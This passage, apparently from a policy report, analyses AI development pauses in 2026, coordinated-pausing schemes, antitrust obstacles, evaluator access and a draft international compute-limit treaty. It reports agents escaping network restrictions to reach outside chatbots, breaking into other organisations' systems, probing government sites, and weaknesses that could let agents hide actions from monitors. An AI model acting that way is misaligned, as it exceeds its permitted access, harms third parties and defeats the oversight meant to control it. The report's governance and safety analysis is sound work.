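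The August restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a developer stopping work because of a test result. OpenAI moved safety research to the new set-up first, so the pause affected other work most.

### How the September pause began and ended

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was meant to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot outside the company. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in the first successful exchange, the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris. The agent then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

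The harm was slight, but OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of these, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

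OpenAI then extended the stop to all its most capable models and said it would never resume training the one involved. It announced this on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) presented the two together, although OpenAI's own report attributes the stop to the incident of 20 September. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

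To decide whether to restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI did not find an easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the day of the incident. It decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so most of its work may have stopped for less time.

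These tests are better evidence than a manager's confidence, because they could have failed and in part did. But OpenAI ran them and judged the results itself. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

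### Whether rivals stopped too

OpenAI's stops did not set off a general halt. A few days before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* calls this a public split between the two companies. By the end of August, Anthropic had disclosed its own, narrower halts. It kept releasing new models through the autumn and postponed its next training run in November, two months after OpenAI had resumed training.

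OpenAI's rivals had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI could prevent attacks by its own agents but not by those of other companies.

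A rival willing to stop only if OpenAI did would have had difficulty, because OpenAI usually disclosed late that it had paused or resumed work. It disclosed its pause in internal use of the long-running model and its two-week training pause only after they had ended. It announced the September pause while it was in force, but training resumed on 1 October and OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October. For those 22 days, a competitor could have believed that training was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

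### What can be known from outside

Outsiders, such as Hugging Face, often found the incidents before the developers described them. Google reported Gemini's break-ins after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, which OpenAI did not confirm. In September, according to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told over 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents.

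All these incidents left traces on somebody else's computers, so pauses after an incident are easier to learn about than pauses after a test. The number of each is a poor guide to how often developers find danger, because outsiders may never learn of an alarming internal test result if the company carries on.

Subject to that caution, three of the six pauses in the table followed something a model had already done, and only one, the August restrictions on Astra, followed a capability evaluation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model's behaviour, and Anthropic says its November delay was a precaution.

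### Restraint, or repairs

On a favourable reading, developers gave up time and money voluntarily and became quicker to act. OpenAI took about eight weeks to act on what its staff first saw in May, but only hours to stop the run in September. It restricted work on Astra on suspicion alone. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its own shares began trading, when investors were already nervous. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety work and build systems that protect its weights from theft. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

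The pauses can also be read as steps that came late and did little to slow the developers. OpenAI's main pause began after its agents had broken into another company. The training pauses lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, and each developer set its own condition for resuming and decided for itself whether it had met that condition. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, the rate Carlsmith cites, it falls by only about 4% in two weeks and 11% in six. A close rival might overtake a developer that paused so briefly, but a developer with a clear lead would lose little of it.

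Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones, so that each model cannot immediately speed up work on the next. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

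The favourable reading fits best where the danger was in a developer's own systems. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop its agents from attacking other companies, and it could make most of the repairs without any rival's help. Its faster response in September was an improvement, even though the automatic stop failed.

The pauses are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the danger came from the model's abilities and no fix were ready. Such a pause might last months or years while competitors caught up, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows the company to continue in that situation unless it is well ahead. No developer in 2026 had to choose between a long pause and its competitive position. In the closest case, Astra, OpenAI judged within four weeks that its safeguards were good enough for release.

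## Joint pauses among developers

A developer would lose less from a long pause if its rivals stopped at the same time. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how developers might arrange this. Under the scheme, a dangerous test result at one company stops similar work at all of them. Other work continues, so the pause is narrower than a general moratorium.

### The five steps

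1. Developers or outside testers evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, limits access to any that people already use, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure, and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
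5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that caused the pause.

Because nobody can withdraw access to published weights, Alaga and Schuett would have members offer frontier models only through hosted access.

A joint pause triggered by any one developer's alarm makes it less likely that danger is missed, but more likely that a false alarm stops harmless work. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. If they act separately, on average one of the five will miss the danger and carry on. If one alarm stops everyone, they carry on only when all five tests miss the danger, which happens about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if all five models are harmless and each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, there is a 41% chance that at least one false alarm stops all five developers.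 The 0.03% and 41% figures assume that the tests fail independently.

The scheme therefore turns the unilateralist's curse around. The most pessimistic test decides for everyone, where before it was the most optimistic developer.

### Four ways to run it

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | What triggers a joint pause | Who checks that developers stop | Who lets them resume | Where it breaks |
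|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Published test results and public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer | One developer ignores the pressure |
| Mutual agreement | A member's model fails an outside test | The other members | The members together | A member pays the penalty and carries on, or a court strikes the agreement down |
| Shared auditor | The auditor finds a failure and tells everyone | The auditor | The auditor | Developers refuse to give one body so much power |
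| Legal duty | A failed test, which the developer must report to a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | The law comes too late, or the regulator is reluctant to use it |

They like the voluntary version least. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were close to it, except that the third step was missing.

A contract is stronger, but courts seldom force a company to do what it promised if it can pay damages instead. If the penalty is $1 billion and six months of work while competitors are paused is worth $5 billion, a company interested only in money would break the pause and pay. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. They also suggest having cloud companies refuse computing power to anyone who breaks a pause, though this would not restrain a developer that owns its data centres.

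They think a shared auditor is the best version that developers might accept soon, with a legal duty to follow. The auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, and would already have enough access to notice some violations. If each developer hired its own auditor, a company that was behind might look for one willing to declare a failure so that it could catch up.

### What counts as failing, and which models are similar

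Alaga and Schuett leave open how badly a model must do in the tests to fail. They want pauses to be rare, because pausing is so disruptive, but they also want no dangerous model to pass. A stricter threshold would catch more dangerous models but also cause more pauses.

The definition of failing would have mattered in the case of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI suspected that the model was Critical more than three weeks before it was sure. If suspicion had counted as failing, a few days of tests at one company would have stopped work at every other company, whereas if only proof had counted, the others would have spent those weeks working on models that might have been just as dangerous. Critical was also a level in OpenAI's own framework, so a rival could have replied that Astra would have passed under the rival's framework.

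Deciding which models are "similar" is at least as hard. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and training compute as possible criteria, and leave the measure to later research. Training compute is the easiest to check, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained a year later with a third as much compute may be equally capable. Two models of the same size can also differ greatly after post-training. Developers keep their architectures and data secret, so a company told that a rival's model had failed might be unable to judge whether its own model was similar.

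A more workable rule might be to run the failed test on every other frontier model and pause training on any that also fail. A shared auditor could do this without telling any company about another's design. But thorough tests take days or weeks, and somebody would have to decide whether the other companies may keep training in the meantime.

Developers might also train their models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett recommend secret test questions and long evaluations with people involved, which are harder to prepare for. Auditors would also need to confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. One way is to compute a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and have the company that hosts the model check that the weights in use still match it.

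### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they will not consider any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

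Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because a catastrophe would fall mainly on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company could spend years in court, lose, and owe three times the damage it caused.

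The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses alone faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A mutual agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still reduces another firm's output. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause dependable, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement.

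The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with an agreement to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would treat the second much more favourably, but that agreement would not guarantee that any company slowed down.

Doubt about the law can discourage cooperation that a court might have allowed. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. An article in Lawfare suggests they may have done so for fear of regulators. Companies also have less guidance than before. The American Action Forum notes that the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The authorities then asked for comments on a replacement.

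### What existing exemptions cover

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to encourage joint research. It requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and it limits plaintiffs to actual damages if the venture's members have notified the government. Two frontier developers could probably use it to build safety tests together. But the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts members' research outside the venture, as a pause is meant to do.

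A less familiar route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence and the Attorney General has approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, and nobody has tried to use the Act to slow an industry down.

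Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up prices told the Supreme Court that government employees had known of their plan, but the Court said this gave them no immunity.

A law requiring developers to stop at a stated level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon. Federal agencies could help by issuing guidelines that commit them to judging safety pauses under the rule of reason, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

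### The proposals of 2026

According to Felstead, Anthropic's research institute wrote in June 2026 that the company would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in a stag hunt has the same preference. The institute wanted several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

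In July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government, in a short letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

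The letter did not ask for a pause, and the comments that signatories published with it show why so many could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the system themselves before the government stepped in, although the letter was addressed to the government. Over a thousand people agreed that the industry should have a way to slow down, but they might not agree on when to use it.

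Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

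He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with the government mediating or waiving antitrust rules where necessary.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and face the problem of verifying them.

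A company can take only the first step alone. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.

Other companies were supportive but gave few specifics. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised the same access for evaluators. According to ABC News, he also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is right about evaluators, whom each company can invite separately, but not about an agreement to limit progress.

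Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later qualified this heavily, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. A company that did this could still use a dangerous model internally, which is where the July attack began. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pointed that month to his company's delay of its Muse model. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

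### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- systems that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other computers
- an internal team that checks whether these systems work
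- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says it may later make sense to turn the promises into law.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also lacks the central parts of Alaga and Schuett's scheme: a level of danger at which a company must stop and a duty to warn the others.

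Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step". It may be one, because companies that had made no such promise now have to find an outside evaluator or explain why they have not. But a company could comply fully with the Accord and still develop AI as fast as it can.

### What evaluators could see by December

Independent evaluation was the part of these plans that had progressed furthest by December 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of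 the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risk, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to the removal.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

METR published its first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its main finding, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.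 Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The range is too wide to prove this, but the report gave outsiders a reason to press the company on it.

The public could not check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up. This is a fair reason for secrecy in a race, but the secrecy means the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's.

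OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to test the company's monitoring. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings.

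Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Each team gets the access it needs for an agreed task, whereas an employee can follow up on something unexpected. Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

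Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for full access. A test of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the dates of the incident support it. Such access would also shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

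METR now works with both companies and is the closest the industry has to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe. Their auditor could also order a pause and decide when it ended. For now, evaluators can only examine and report, and the companies choose the evaluators.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, similarly accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" that would hold China back.

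Amodei's own essay gives the objection some support, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alaga and Schuett also recognise that a leading developer might declare a false alarm to hold its rivals back. They propose letting outside researchers examine the tests, and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a result would probably require several teams.

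Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends largely on whether it caps the rate of improvement or the level of capability. Suppose one company's models score 100 on some scale and another's score 80. If both may improve by no more than 10 points a year, the leader can stay 20 points ahead for as long as the limit lasts. If neither may go above 100 until safeguards are ready, the second company can catch up in two years at 10 points a year. Alaga and Schuett's scheme works more like a cap on capability, because a model well behind the one that failed may not count as similar, in which case its developer would not have to pause.

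The objection is a good reason to keep the leading companies from setting the limits and deciding when to lift them. Felstead similarly wants any antitrust exemption to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. But the objection does not show that the danger is false, because a company can profit from a true warning.

### The biologists' pause of 1974

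Scientists have managed a joint pause before. By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

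As far as is known, researchers respected the request to pause, even though nobody had been harmed and nobody knew whether anyone would be. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, while the riskiest experiments should wait. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

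The pause followed nearly the same steps as Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and it lasted only seven months. It also began on suspicion alone. But several things that made it work are missing in AI:

- A biologist knew whether an experiment involved a tumour virus. A developer cannot be sure whether its model is similar to one that failed.
- Public bodies such as the NIH paid for much of the research and could refuse money to anyone who broke the rules. Frontier developers raise their own.
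- A biologist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery. The first big company in the field, Genentech, opened only in 1976, so there were hardly any investors or customers to lose.
- The scientists could agree on a safeguard within months. AI developers are still learning how to contain their agents, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

AI does have fewer organisations to persuade, since only a handful can build a frontier model.

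Even in biology, the pause had limits. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The meeting also left most decisions to the scientists who did the work, and set aside questions about weapons and ethics. Karpf's question of who should set the pace would have been fair in 1975 too.

### Which laws could compel a stop

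The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If a developer breaks the rules, or if the tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask it to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion.

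This power mainly affects sales in Europe. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so the Commission could keep an American model from European customers while its developer continued training the next one in California. The prospect of losing those customers might still make a developer more careful during training.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services have a similar limit. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks them, but the rules do not cover research the company has not offered to the public.

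The United States has no federal law that lets an agency stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, might step in using its existing powers against deceptive business practices. In past cases, the FTC has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. It might be able to bring a similar case against a developer that publicly promised to pause, but only after the developer had broken that promise. The laws of California and New York punish violations with fines, and neither clearly gives officials the power to order a halt.

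In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would go further. It would rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits that would keep AI from taking over AI research completely. Such speed limits would apply to training and internal use, which the European and Chinese rules mostly do not cover. They would also give American developers a lawful way to slow down together, though they would not bind anyone abroad.

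## Halting agreements between states

An American limit on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese developers, and no authority above both governments can impose a limit on everyone. Enforcing a treaty depends on what other governments are willing to do when one government breaks it, whereas a company that breaks a contract can be taken to court.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A longer halt would therefore have to cover nearly every country that could build a frontier model.

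Each government also fears that the other has a secret project, even if each would rather stop as long as the other does, as in a stag hunt. Each can see that the other's companies have ended their training runs, but an army or intelligence service may still be training models in an undeclared data centre. Either government may then start its own secret project as insurance, even if it would prefer that both stop. Nuclear powers have eased a similar fear by counting each other's missiles. AI is harder to check, because the chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a new model.

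### A draft treaty

The draft agreement Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed design for a halt between states. Member states would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the working rules cover things inspectors can count or examine.

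| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training runs | None above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22 to 10^24 |
| Further training of models that already exist | None above 10^23 FLOP |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared sites that inspectors can monitor |
| Deadline | 120 days to find, list and gather these chips, then a new list every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
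| Broken or surplus chips | Count as working until inspectors see them destroyed |
| Research | None that makes general AI models more capable or helps people evade the inspections |

Many developers have used the H100 chip to train AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The separate limit on further training is meant for the 50 to 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from running them, but it might stop large improvements to them.

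A developer that needed approval for a training run would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and estimate how much computing the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be on site, and either side could refuse permission. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause.

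The two governments would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower a compute limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either government could therefore bring back a dangerously high limit by withholding its consent. The Council would also need to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where one member suspects another of cheating. Negotiators would have to make sure neither government could block an inspection of its own sites.

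Much of this has precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and made the naval powers scrap dozens of them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years under START I, the two countries' 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. There is also a precedent for including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. It does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

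These cases show that governments have accepted such rules, but not that the rules would be enough for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then acquired them. The treaty is still useful despite these failures. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a halt would fail as soon as one state built it.

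To enforce the halt, members would refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it. They would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, they could disrupt the violator's AI project by other means. These threats are believable against a small state, but much less so against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. If either of them broke the agreement, the most likely punishment would be that the other started racing too.

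That punishment deters cheating only if the other country has time to respond. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, which means a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. Running at 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about a month. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the members destroyed their chips and chip factories, but they chose the more permissive version partly because governments would find it easier to accept.

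### How inspectors would check

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures that a halt might use. It rates 15 high (no technical obstacles), 12 medium (significant work needed) and 8 low (no working prototype). The grades date from July 2025, so some of the tools may have improved since. They also exclude political feasibility, so tracking leading researchers' movements and employers is rated high even though many people would object to it.

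| Step | What inspectors could use now | What engineers or governments must still develop | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Sales records, visits, intelligence reports | Chips that reliably report where they are | Chips sold before tracking began; smuggled chips |
| Monitoring data centres | Cameras, resident inspectors, electricity records | Agreed rules on which sites to watch | Small sites, and large ones hidden among other buildings |
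| Checking what the chips are doing | Switching chips off, limiting the links between them, measuring them from outside | Secure monitoring built into chips | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Restricting algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | A precise definition of forbidden research | Ideas developed in private, or by AI |

New chips are fairly easy to track because they come from only a few dozen advanced factories. Chips already sold are harder to track, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments can rely on owners to declare them, because each side would assume that the other was hiding some. Even a tiny undeclared share would be dangerous if it contained enough chips. If a country had a million H100s and failed to declare 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40% of full speed.

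Smuggling of AI chips is a real possibility. In November 2026 the US government was investigating a possible case, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chips that report their own location might help, but Barnett and colleagues gave that technology a low grade, and Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get round it, for instance by refusing to update a chip's software.

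Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are, and inspectors and cameras can monitor the known sites without any new technology. Small data centres and groups of chips just below the limit are harder to detect. Ten groups of 16 H100s, costing about $5 million in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks if they worked together at full speed. The draft bans linking groups in this way, but enforcing the ban would depend on detecting the link.

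Inspectors inside a data centre have to tell training apart from ordinary use. Crude methods already work, such as switching chips off or limiting the connections between them so that thousands can't train one model together. Finer methods would let more harmless work continue with fewer visits, but monitoring through software and monitoring through secure parts of the chip both received low grades, and software is easier to tamper with. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from ordinary use, because much of its computing goes into having the model produce answers, which looks like serving customers.

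Inspectors also create a security risk. To approve a run, American and Chinese officials would see the methods of each other's companies. The draft forbids them to take away data or storage devices, but they would remember what they had read. A government might refuse thorough inspections for this reason even if it was complying with the agreement.

Research is the hardest activity to check because a better algorithm can begin as an idea in someone's head. Scher and colleagues find some reassurance in how few people can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and look for unfamiliar techniques in approved training runs. The small number is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because Claude now leads part of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's count, and a secret project might need far fewer people. The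 researchers or their AI would still need chips to test their ideas at scale, so monitoring computing power would slow forbidden research even if inspectors missed it.

### How a compute limit wears away

The draft relies on unmonitored chips being too slow to train a dangerous model. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, and so about 100 weeks to reach 10^24. If algorithms improve, the same chips can produce an equally capable model sooner. The table compares the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use with a hypothetical case in which a research ban slows progress so much that the computing needed halves only every three years.

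| Years after the halt begins | Weeks needed if algorithms improve threefold a year | Weeks needed if the requirement halves every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 79 |
| 2 | 11 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 50 |
| 6 | Less than 1 | 25 |

The draft limits the total speed of a group of chips rather than the number of chips, so faster chips would not change these figures. But without a research ban, after three years a group too small to need monitoring could train a model in a month that would have taken it nearly two years at the start. Members could lower the limits, but they would then have to find and inspect many more machines.

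The table covers only models as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP at the start of the halt. Scher and colleagues expected a model trained with that much computing to be harmless with 2025 algorithms, so the first year or two of erosion would not necessarily be dangerous. A halt lasting decades would depend almost entirely on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify. If a new kind of AI needed far less computing, a limit on chips might stop working with little warning.

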